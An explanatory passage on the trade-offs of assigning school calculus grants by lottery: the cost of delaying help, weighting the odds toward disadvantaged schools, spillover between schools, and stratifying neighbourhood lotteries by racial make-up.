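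However, waiting can harm students. At 100 grants a year, reaching 490 schools would take five years, so a student who started in the first year at one of the last schools to receive a grant would graduate before the course arrived. If the city already has good evidence that disadvantaged schools would benefit most, an equal lottery delays help for the students with the strongest claim to it.

The city can give those schools better odds and still learn from the results, as long as it records the odds and adjusts for them. The estimates will be less precise, so if 80% of a group's schools start early instead of 50%, the city needs about 56% more schools for the same precision. The city could also fund the clearest cases immediately and hold the lottery only among schools near the cut-off, where it has the least reason to prefer one school to another. But it would then learn little about schools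 outside the lottery, including any whose benefits the model had badly underestimated.

Lotteries for individual schools can also mislead when students travel between schools. If students at a waiting school take calculus at a funded neighbour, the comparison will understate the benefit of the course. Randomising whole neighbourhoods reduces this problem, but it leaves fewer units to compare and makes everyone in a late neighbourhood wait. Where neighbourhoods are racially segregated, an unlucky draw could delay most of one group's grants. The city can prevent this by holding separate lotteries among neighbourhoods with similar racial make-up, so that each group receives a fair share of the early grants.
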